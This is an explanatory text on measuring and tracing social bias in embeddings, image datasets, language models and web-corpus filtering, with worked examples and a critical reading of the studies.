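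Older language software gave each word a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published a way to measure stereotypes in embeddings. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains that they adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to reveal people's biases.

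The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For a single target word w,

s(w) = average cosine between w and the words in A − average cosine between w and the words in B

and the size of the effect is

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across X and Y

As a made-up example, let X be "executive" and "salary", Y be "home" and "wedding", A be men's names and B be women's names. If s is 0.10 and 0.06 for the words in X and −0.04 and −0.08 for those in Y, the averages differ by 0.14. Dividing that by the standard deviation of all four values, about 0.084, gives a d of about 1.7. To check whether chance could explain this difference, a program shuffles the target words between X and Y and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words can be split evenly between X and Y in only six ways, so a real test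 needs longer lists.

Caliskan and colleagues found career words closer to men's names and family words closer to women's, according to *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020). They also compared the distance between women's names and occupations with US labour statistics. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) concludes from their work that text carries true associations as well as stereotypes, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

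The effect size can mislead because it is relative to the spread of the scores. If every s in the example were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.7. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias. Current language models give a word different numbers in every sentence, so the original test is mostly of historical interest for text. Researchers still use a version of it on image models.

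### Age and gender online

People disagree about whether common stereotypes are accurate, and for most traits there is no agreed truth to compare them with. Age is an exception, because US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compares the census data with nearly 1.4 million online images and videos.

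In one study, women looked younger than men in every source the researchers examined. In one test, people judged the age and gender of faces in 657,035 Google images for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "banker". Bias among the judges can't explain the whole result, because women were also younger in two image sets where the true ages were public, by 6.5 years on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia. Those two sets show celebrities, though, and the researchers think hiring in the entertainment industry probably contributes to the gap.

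The census comparison is more informative, although it can only be made by industry because the census does not publish age and gender together for each occupation. In production and services, women were older than men in every census year, but in Google's images of the same industries, the men were older.

The paper also says that the age gap is starkest for jobs with higher status and earnings. The gap's correlation is 0.08 with status as rated by the public and 0.11 with earnings. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large, but each accounts for only about 1% of the variation, so "starkest" seems too strong.

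The pattern extends to text. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other language models showed similar patterns. In June 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, it gave older men the highest scores, though it scored young women higher than young men.

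The images may also affect people. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched for pictures of occupations and chose one for each. Those who chose a picture of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation to be 1.75 years lower than a control group did, and those who chose a picture of a man estimated it to be 0.64 years higher. Participants' earlier beliefs may explain some of this, since they picked the images themselves. The researchers partly accounted for that by also comparing them with control participants who already associated the occupation with women.

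### The people in LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Its captions are a poor guide to who is in the pictures, for the reasons already given, so Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the pictures themselves:

1. **Finding people.** Software drew 276.8 million boxes around what it took to be people. Someone checked 200 images and found that 82.5% were right, 10% had a box around something else and 7.5% were missing a person.
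2. **Dropping tiny figures.** The team discarded boxes with a side under 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
3. **Labelling gender.** Three models that can describe images labelled 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team chose 100,000, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used them to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled every box.
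4. **Labelling race and ethnicity.** The team searched the captions for countries and other terms associated with seven groups. The same three models labelled 7 million boxes from those images, and a second classifier learned from the ones on which they agreed.

The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of held-out images, but the three models had agreed on nearly all of those images, so they were probably easy. On two outside datasets it scored 95% and 90%. For race and ethnicity, two people labelled 648 images by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.654 with each other and averaged 0.638 with the classifier. The classifier therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, which isn't very well. The two people often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

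About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The classifier labelled the people in about 28% of the boxes as White, roughly four times as many as in the next largest group, Black people. It could not assign a race for more than half of the boxes.

The researchers then took every image whose caption contained one of 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of those images with its usual share. The last column shows the change as an approximate PMI.

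| Group | Change in share with crime words | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 1.6 |
| Men | +57% | 0.7 |
| Black | +51% | 0.6 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 0.3 |
| Latino | +19% | 0.3 |
| South Asian | +13% | 0.2 |
| White | −22% | −0.4 |
| East Asian | −22% | −0.4 |

The figure for men is larger than it looks, because a group that makes up about half of the images can at most double its share, while a small group can easily triple its share.

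Excluding neutral captions, 33% of captions of men were negative in tone, compared with 21% of captions of women. Captions of Middle Eastern people were the most negative, at 40%.

A picture with a crime word in its caption may show a victim, a police officer or an actor. The figures therefore measure how often a group appears beside such words, not how often captions describe its members as suspects or criminals. A model that learns from co-occurrence may also fail to distinguish the two.

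Labelling errors could make the figures too high or too low. Suppose a group really appears in 2% of all images and 8% of those with crime words, a fourfold increase. If the classifier recognises 80% of the group and wrongly assigns 3% of everyone else to it, the measured shares are 4.5% and 9.2%, only a twofold increase. Random errors like these make a stereotype look weaker. But the researchers noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was barely visible. If the race classifier similarly treats a desert or a military setting as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern, war reporting would inflate the +206% figure. Checking a few hundred of the crime-word images by hand would help show whether this happens.

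### From the dataset to the models

The labels also allowed Girrbach and colleagues to compare the dataset with models trained on it or on similar data. For each of 2,261 words that appeared at least 100 times, they took the images that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women. The words came mainly from the list of social categories in Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), *Online images amplify gender bias*.

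They measured the models in two ways. CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture, so they compared each word's average cosine similarity to pictures of women with its average similarity to pictures of men, much as Caliskan and colleagues had done with words. Stable Diffusion makes pictures from text, so they used it to generate up to 100 usable pictures of each category and counted the women.

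A straight-line fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words for CLIP, depending on which photographs the researchers used to represent women and men, and about 64% for Stable Diffusion. They summarise this as 60% to 70% of gender bias being predictable from direct co-occurrence. Fitting a curve instead explained only one to three percentage points more of the variation.

The R² of 60% to 70% shows how well the data predicts *which* words lean towards women or men. It doesn't show how far they lean, so it doesn't mean that 60% to 70% of the bias comes from the data. If a model exactly doubled every imbalance, so that 60% women in the data became 70% and 40% became 30%, R² would be 100% even though half of the resulting imbalance arose in the model. The unexplained part can't all be attributed to the model either, because some of it is measurement error and some comes from indirect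 links, where a word picks up an association from its neighbours.

The result is also a correlation, since nobody changed the co-occurrences and retrained the model to see whether its bias changed. The Stable Diffusion versions were trained on subsets of a larger LAION collection. They process prompts with a text encoder trained on data that OpenAI never published, and the encoder could have learned the same stereotypes there. Direct influence from the data is still the most plausible explanation for such a close match.

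The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. This study therefore does not show that the models learned the dataset's over-representation of Middle Eastern and Black people beside crime words.

### When language models acquire stereotypes

A few developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved at intervals during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used more than 780 checkpoints from models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters to find out when stereotypes appear.

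The bias scores come from two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 sentence pairs) and StereoSet (2,106). One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it, for example by saying that young people, not old people, can't learn new tricks. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A score of 50% is supposed to mean the model has no preference.

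In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the scores rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining, and then levelled off. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% before training to 55.9% after 10,000 steps, about half a percent of full pretraining, but only to 57.7% after 20,000. General language ability improved over the same period.

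Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are simply frequent co-occurrences, which a model learns along with everything else that makes its text fluent. To test this, they calculated PMI for the key words in each pair, using samples of the models' own training text and counting words as together if they were within 40 words of each other. In a sentence about lazy or diligent Italians, for instance, the comparison is

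PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

They then correlated this difference with the model's preference, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no link before training. From step 2,000 onwards, models were more likely to prefer the stereotype where the text favoured it, on both benchmarks and in both model families. This is better evidence than the matching timing, since any two things that rise early and then level off will be correlated.

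Tuning the models to follow instructions changed their preference for stereotypes little. For professions, the preference was 14.1% stronger after tuning in OLMo 2 and 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2, and for race it fell slightly in all three model families compared. The researchers also copied internal activity from a model before tuning into the same model after tuning, and vice versa. The copied activity restored the stereotyped preference about as well as the model's own activity did, so tuning seems to leave the underlying associations in place. These results don't show whether a tuned chatbot will express those associations, because both benchmarks measure the probability of ready-made sentences, not what the model writes in reply to a question.

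### Removing sources had uneven effects

If stereotypes come from the training text, removing the worst of it should reduce them. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their training text. Some used Dolma 1.7, an open corpus, with one or two sources removed.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| All of Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% | 61.0% |
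| Without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Without Flan (instructions and answers) | 55.3% | 61.4% |
| Without code | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| Without mathematics and code | 56.5% | 61.6% |

Each figure has a margin of error of just over two points, so none of these differences means much. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Blending two corpora also had unpredictable results. On StereoSet, a 75/25 mixture scored 63.5%, higher than either corpus alone (61.9% and 61.0%).

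Every removal raised the CrowS-Pairs score for stereotypes about physical appearance, but all four models were compared with the same baseline, and a baseline that happened to score low would produce the same pattern. The category has only 72 pairs. Its score varied by 19.4 points across ten copies of a smaller model that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text, more than the 15.3 points across all 25 corpora.

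The overall CrowS-Pairs score varied more between corpora (from 52.0% to 59.8%) than between random copies (from 48.8% to 52.8%), so the text probably affects the score. A quality filter had heavily cut both the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring corpus. Removing one ordinary source may have little effect because the same associations appear throughout the remaining text.

These models were small, and the ones in the source experiment were trained on only 100 billion tokens. Leading commercial models are much larger, so the results may not apply to them.

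The benchmarks are a bigger worry. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined both and found that it is often unclear what they measure and that many items rest on unstated assumptions. Yahia and colleagues used a revised CrowS-Pairs that corrects some of the original sentences, and they list their choice of benchmarks as a limitation.

Their own figures also show that 50% isn't a true neutral point. Before any training, when OLMo 2 1B could not have learned a stereotype, it preferred the stereotype in 57% of the gender pairs and only 21% of the religion pairs. These preferences must come from the wording of the sentences. After 20,000 training steps, the religion score was 41%, which looks like a bias against stereotypes but was nearly twice the starting value. Changes from the untrained model's scores are therefore more trustworthy than the scores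 themselves.

### Whether models exaggerate the data

A model can be more stereotyped than the examples it learned from, which researchers call bias amplification. One cause is training to reduce errors. Suppose a model learns to guess the gender of nurses from the 200 images above, of which 80% show women. If it always answers "woman", it is wrong 20% of the time. If it answers "woman" for a random 80% of nurses, it is wrong 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Training therefore favours always answering "woman", which raises the proportion of women from 80% in the images to 100% in the model's answers.

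Models that generate text or pictures draw from a range of possible outputs, so they need not do this. A common setting called temperature (T) can still have a similar effect when it is set below 1. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, an 80% chance of "she" becomes 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

To measure amplification in Stable Diffusion, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the percentage of women in generated pictures (G) and in training pictures (T) for 62 occupations:

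amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average across all occupations was 12.57 points.

Much of this came from comparing prompts with captions that were worded differently. A typical prompt, "a photo of the face of an engineer", did not mention gender, but 59.5% of the captions did. Caption writers also mentioned gender more often when it was unexpected, in 68% of captions for female mechanics and 30% for male ones. Among engineers, 40% of the pictures whose captions gave a gender showed women, compared with only 10% of the others. The gender balance in the model's images matched that of the pictures whose captions, like the prompts, left gender out.

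| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Only similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the amplification because many of those captions specify a gender. For captions that don't, the figure was 2.05. Some amplification also remains unexplained. With prompts that began "A portrait photo of", it was still 8.72 points after the researchers matched the captions as closely as they could.

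Seshadri and colleagues show that the model mostly reproduces its data when the comparison is fair. That makes no practical difference to someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten. People often write short prompts that leave gender out, so a reviewer who wants to predict what users will see should give more weight to captions without gender words than to the dataset as a whole.

"Amplification" can also mean exaggeration compared with the real world, as it does for Guilbeault and colleagues. If 16% of real engineers were women, the training pictures (25% women) would be less skewed than reality, and the generated pictures (10%) would be more skewed. The model would have amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points relative to its data and by 6 relative to the world. Anyone reporting amplification should state which baseline they used.

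### The dispute over data and design

In June 2020, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. Other researchers objected that this excused the people who design the systems, and the argument became so heated that LeCun left the site. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper about the dispute, describes much of it as people talking past one another.

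The studies of LAION-400M, Stable Diffusion and OLMo 2 are good evidence that the data matters a great deal. On a much smaller scale, Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a model only on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Gender and kinship, both central to those novels, were the most prominent themes they traced in the model.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, responded to the data-only view in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021). Her essay argues that some design choices are better than others for the same data, and that changing them can be less work than collecting comprehensive data. Fixing the data is also demanding, according to the summary of the essay in *Bias in the Machine?*, because the team must know in advance which attributes will cause harm and have complete, reliable labels for them.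 Even then, the model may infer an attribute from other information.

The clearest test is to keep the data the same and change the design. Differential privacy, for example, stops a model from revealing anyone's record, usually by limiting how much each training example can change the model and adding random noise. This reduces accuracy more where there are few examples to learn from, and Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?* explains that accuracy falls for under-represented groups. In the health service's skin images, group B has 500 pictures and would probably lose more accuracy than group A.

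Compression is another example. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) compares groups of 30 compressed and uncompressed models and finds the images on which the groups' usual answers differ. Both kinds of model learned from the same data, so compression must have caused those differences. Hooker also mentions training length, which can matter because models tend to learn rare patterns late.

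The studies of data and the studies of model design measured different things. Girrbach and colleagues compared thousands of words within each model, so they could detect the effect of the data but not of any design choice that shifts every word the same way. The privacy and compression studies mostly measure accuracy on small groups, not stereotypes. So it is quite possible that data explains most of the differences between stereotypes, while design has a large effect on who gets wrong answers.

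Some of the disagreement is also about words. The hospital software that used costs to find sick patients had a bad label, which could be called a data problem because labels are part of the data, or a design problem because someone chose what to predict. *Fuck the Algorithm* separates where bias enters from who is responsible for it, and concludes that bias can enter through data collection, algorithm design and model building. Even if all of a model's bias came from its captions, the developers would still have chosen to train on them.

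A reviewer can't approve a model by checking only its dataset, or assume that a biased model's dataset is at fault. A team that has the resources could train one design on two datasets, and two designs on one dataset, to see whether the dataset or the design affects bias more.

### Accurate statistics and unfair decisions

Guilbeault and colleagues found an age gap online that did not exist in the workforce as a whole. Other associations are accurate, but a model that uses them can still treat people unfairly.

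Suppose that 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B can do a certain job. An employer uses software to compare applicants in pairs, one from each group, with nothing else to distinguish them. If the software uses these correct percentages and always picks the applicant more likely to be able to do the job, a difference of 10 percentage points gives group A every job, even though half of group B's applicants could do the work. An audit of the software's probabilities would still find them accurate.

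With better information about each person, the group matters much less. If everyone takes a skills test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, an applicant from A who passes has a 93% chance of being able to do the job, and one from B who passes has a 90% chance. An applicant from A who fails has only a 14% chance, so the software will rank applicants from B who pass above applicants from A who fail. But it will still choose the applicant from A whenever both pass, so the employer has to decide whether it may consider group membership at all.

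A selection of statements can also be unfair even if each one is true. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial image-labeling software on photographs of members of the US Congress. Pictures of women received three times as many labels about physical appearance as pictures of men. The researchers call such labels "correct and biased at the same time" because the software selects a few of many possible true descriptions, so checking each label for accuracy would not have revealed the bias.

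Using group averages can be fair. A doctor uses one when checking a 70-year-old more carefully for skin cancer than a 20-year-old, and few patients would object, since age affects the disease directly and the extra attention helps the person who gets it. It is much harder to defend marking down a woman's résumé because women with her job title tend to have less experience, especially when the résumé lists her own experience.

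## Checking what filtering removed

A team that builds a web corpus usually discards most of the pages it collects, and the finished dataset contains no record of them. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), an English corpus, kept 365 million of 1.1 billion pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. If a group is missing from such a corpus, its members may have written little online, or a cleaning rule may have deleted what they wrote. A reviewer needs the rejected pages to find out which.

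Cleaning usually means identifying each page's language, deleting pages that contain words on a blocklist, scoring pages for toxicity and quality, and removing duplicates. The order varies, and each step applies only to what the earlier steps kept.

### Language identification

A language filter estimates the probability that a page is in a given language and removes pages below a cut-off. C4's cut-off for English was 99%. Pages that mix languages or contain many foreign names score lower, so the filter tends to remove English written outside the main English-speaking countries.

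Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, measured this on 10.3 million sites with an "about" page. They extracted the owners' interests, occupations and countries from those pages and ran ten language and quality filters on another page from each site. CLD2, one of the language identifiers, removed pages associated with East Asia 2.4 times as often as those associated with Northern Europe. Part of the gap came from subject matter, since 29% of the East Asian sites were in a single low-scoring cluster about products and equipment. But Asian pages still had the lowest language scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length. The true losses may be larger, because every page in the study had already passed another language identifier.

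Language identifiers can do much worse on smaller languages. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliWeb v1*, tested three identifiers on 200 texts, 40 of them in Somali. An older tool, langdetect, had an F1 score of 0.88, while fastText, which several large corpora rely on, scored 0.14. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses Somali texts or labels other languages as Somali. The test was small, but the two scores' confidence intervals are far apart.

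When Dahir built a Somali corpus from existing collections, the language check removed only 0.2% of documents because the people who made those collections had already sorted them by language. A low removal rate at one step can mean that an earlier step had already removed the unwanted documents.

### Word blocklists

C4's builders deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, whatever the context. The list's original purpose was to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

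Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. Only 31% of a sample of rejected pages fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law or politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read some of these pages and found that most were sexual or offensive, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not.

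Dodge and colleagues also used a classifier trained on tweets to estimate each page's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages the classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned English.

The 42% figure is uncertain because the classifier works poorly on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of the dialect to check C4 pages that the classifier had assigned to it. The speakers found recognisable features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the classifier's confidence was 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those where it was over 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The direction of the finding still seems right, because a separate tool looked for 17 grammatical features,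 such as the missing verb in "he running", and all of them were less frequent in the version of C4 filtered with the blocklist.

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores a whole passage, so in principle it can distinguish an insult from a discussion of insults. But it is trained on human ratings and can pick up the raters' bias against minority dialects. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters and found that most were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American English, particularly in social media posts and song lyrics.

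*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and identified eight strategies for removing harmful text from pretraining data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four well-documented filters by running them on sentences from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl. The table shows how often each filter flagged sentences that mentioned cisgender and transgender people.

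| Filter | How it works | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | List of sexual words, also used for C4 | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma | Classifier trained on comments rated for toxicity | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Hatebase | List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| HateBERT | Language model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The paper concludes that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, "particularly" transgender people, but its figures show this only for the Shutterstock list. That list also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men, while the other three filters showed little difference between the two.

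These percentages are not removal rates for ordinary text, because the researchers calculated them among 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about each group, and the four filters together flag 1,000 about cisgender people and 500 about transgender people. If the Shutterstock list accounts for 48.5% of the first set and 76.8% of the second, it removes 485 sentences about cisgender people and only 384 about transgender people. The real totals may well point the other way, but the published percentages can't settle it. (The description of the set is also doubtful. If every sentence had a flag from at least one filter, the four rates for a group would add up to at least 100%, and for cisgender people they add up to 77%.)

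Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a description of how to examine a wart, so filtering medical text this way could remove useful material. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and other safety systems disagreed, which are likely to be the hard cases, so the 88.5% isn't an estimate of how often filters are wrong on the web as a whole. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences.

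### Quality classifiers

Quality filters usually score text by how closely it resembles a chosen set of texts. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, then used its scores to decide which web pages to keep. Such a filter is likely to remove more of the writing of people who cover other subjects or write less formally.

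Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest, with the average score one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. School and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

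Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The score was also a poor measure of other kinds of quality. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues found the same sensitivity to topic across the web. A similar classifier removed 33% of home inspectors' pages when they discarded the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, and it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages when they retained only the top 10%. Simple rules about length, repetition and common words removed 47% of pages about women's fashion but 19% of those about law. Fashion sites often consist of pictures and product names, so they contain little prose to assess.

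Some expected biases did not appear. Pages by individuals generally did better than pages by organisations, and Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the effect was small.

A quality filter can remove documents even when they come from the same source as its reference text. Dahir's filter compared short sequences of letters in each Somali document with those in longer Wikipedia articles and dropped the lowest-scoring 15% of documents. It removed 21% of the documents from Wikipedia and 6% of those from CC100, a general web collection.

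### Duplicates

Web pages are often copied, and a model that sees the same page hundreds of times may memorise it. In a Somali collection whose makers described it as cleaned, Dahir found that 17% of the documents were exact copies. Dahir also removed near-copies, which were documents that shared at least 80% of their three-word sequences, and kept the longest version of each.

There seems to be much less evidence about whose writing deduplication removes. It is most likely to remove texts that people repeat on purpose, such as prayers, song lyrics and public notices. If two clinics' vaccination notices differ only in the address, deduplication could remove one of them, and the corpus would lose that clinic's address. This may matter more in a small language, where such texts can make up a larger share of what is online.

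### Filters for captioned images

Builders of image datasets often use OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each caption fits its picture, then discard pairs that score below a threshold. LAION-400M was filtered this way, so counts of people in that dataset cover only the pairs that passed the filter.

CLIP learned from English captions. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied the usual CLIP filter, which keeps the best-scoring 30%, to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the web. About 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of those passed. These figures imply that only about 20% of the other captions passed and that the English share rose to about 57%.

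The filter also widened an existing gender gap. Among pictures in which software found exactly one face, pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification". It didn't happen for every group. White people were the majority before filtering, but pictures of Black people were more likely to pass than pictures of White people, and pictures of Asian people were the least likely. Captions with words such as "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Some of these differences could come from how carefully websites describe their pictures, and the study could not separate this effect from CLIP's biases.

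In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested how filtering by language affects the trained model. They trained some models only on image-caption pairs with English captions and others on pairs from all languages, with captions machine-translated into English. Every model trained on the same number of pairs. On Dollar Street's photographs of household objects, the English-only models were right 29.9% of the time for the poorest homes and 62.4% for the richest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. For the models trained on all languages, the gap was 27.4 points, about a sixth smaller.

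Training on worldwide data lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 70.4% to 68.2%, so a team that looked only at that benchmark would have kept the filter. But models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English pairs matched or beat the English-only models on the popular benchmarks, and still did better on pictures from other regions.

### The case for filtering

Unfiltered web data contains a lot of pornography, hate speech and computer-generated clutter, and some of it appears in models' output. Stranisci and colleagues cite pretraining experiments by Longpre and colleagues in which toxicity filtering made unsafe output less common but also lowered benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion often produced hateful or sexualised pictures. The model was trained on data from LAION-5B, in which an investigation later found thousands of images of child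 sexual abuse. The dataset's makers had already filtered it, so the case supports improving filters rather than abandoning them.

Another argument for filtering is that low-quality text wastes computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that whether it does depends on the size of the model and the length of training. They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filtered versions than with the raw text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the raw text than with any filtered version, given enough passes over the data.

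The larger models could even cope with pages whose words had been put in random order. The team added up to twice as much of this shuffled text as real text, and a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better than it had without it. The shuffled pages may have helped because they still show which words occur together. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for models that handle images, where keeping a broad dataset worked better than aggressively removing low-rated examples.

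These results weaken the argument that filtering is always necessary for a capable model, but they don't show that unfiltered data is safe. Mohri and colleagues mostly measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaned or synthetic datasets, and did not test for toxic output or for accuracy on particular dialects. They also expect filtering to remain useful when computing power is limited. By their projection, raw Common Crawl would overtake a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Most teams will therefore keep filtering and will need to know what it removes.

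### Auditing a filter

Suppose the health service wants to train a language model on 100,000 public forum posts about skin problems, 90,000 in standard English and 10,000 in a minority dialect. It plans to filter the posts with a blocklist.

The team has to arrange the audit before it filters anything, because nobody can sample posts that a program has already deleted. It should store a random sample of rejected posts, with the rule that rejected each one, and a sample of the raw data. Running every filter separately on the raw sample stops an early step from hiding the effect of a later one. (Illegal images are an exception, and the team should follow the law on reporting and deleting them.)

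The next step is to calculate each group's removal rate, the number of posts removed divided by the number before filtering. If software labeled the posts by dialect, speakers of those dialects should check a sample of the labels first. Here the blocklist removes 6% of the standard posts and 24% of the dialect posts. At 6%, it would have removed 600 dialect posts instead of 2,400, a difference of 1,800.

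A higher rejection rate doesn't prove the filter made mistakes, since one forum may attract more spam, so someone has to read the posts. The readers should include speakers of the dialect, and they should judge a mixture of rejected and kept posts without knowing which were rejected. Suppose they read 200 rejected posts from each group and find that 50 of the standard ones and 140 of the dialect ones are harmless. If those proportions hold for all the rejected posts, the filter wrongly removed about 1,350 standard posts (1.5% of that group's posts) and 1,680 dialect posts (16.8%).

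The reading also shows that this happens because three of the listed words are ordinary greetings in the dialect. The team takes them off the list, runs the filter again and reads a fresh sample.

| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Posts before filtering | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Removed by the original list | 5,400 (6%) | 2,400 (24%) |
| Harmless posts among them (estimate) | 1,350 | 1,680 |
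| Removed by the shorter list | 5,100 (5.7%) | 900 (9%) |
| Harmless posts among them (estimate) | 1,150 | 330 |

The change keeps about 1,550 more harmless posts and about 250 more harmful ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the model's purpose and its other safeguards. The removal rates still differ, but the team shouldn't force them to be equal, because part of the remaining gap comes from posts the team wants to remove.

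Other filters need different changes. A language identifier can score paragraphs instead of whole pages, so that the filter doesn't remove an English page because of one Chinese paragraph. The team can train a quality classifier on good forum posts as well as Wikipedia. After any change, the team should also calculate removal rates for the whole sequence of filters, since a toxicity classifier may delete the same greetings that the shorter blocklist now lets through.

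## Choosing a repair and testing whether it worked

Shortening a blocklist helps only if the blocklist caused the problem. If a group is missing because no clinic saw its members, or if a label undercounts its illnesses, the team needs a different repair. The table lists problems a check might find and the repair to try first for each.

| What the check found | Repair to try first | How it can fail |
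|---|---|---|
| Too few records from a group whose cases look different | Collect more from that group | The new records come from one clinic, and the model learns to recognise the clinic |
| Plenty of records from every group, in the wrong proportions | Reweight or resample | The records in a group aren't typical of it |
| A label that is wrong more often for one group | Change the label | The new label is a poor proxy too |
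| Facts missing from captions or notes | Give annotators new instructions | Nobody recorded the fact at the time |
| Stereotyped wording | Edit the text, or add copies with the group terms swapped | The stereotype survives in words that nobody listed |
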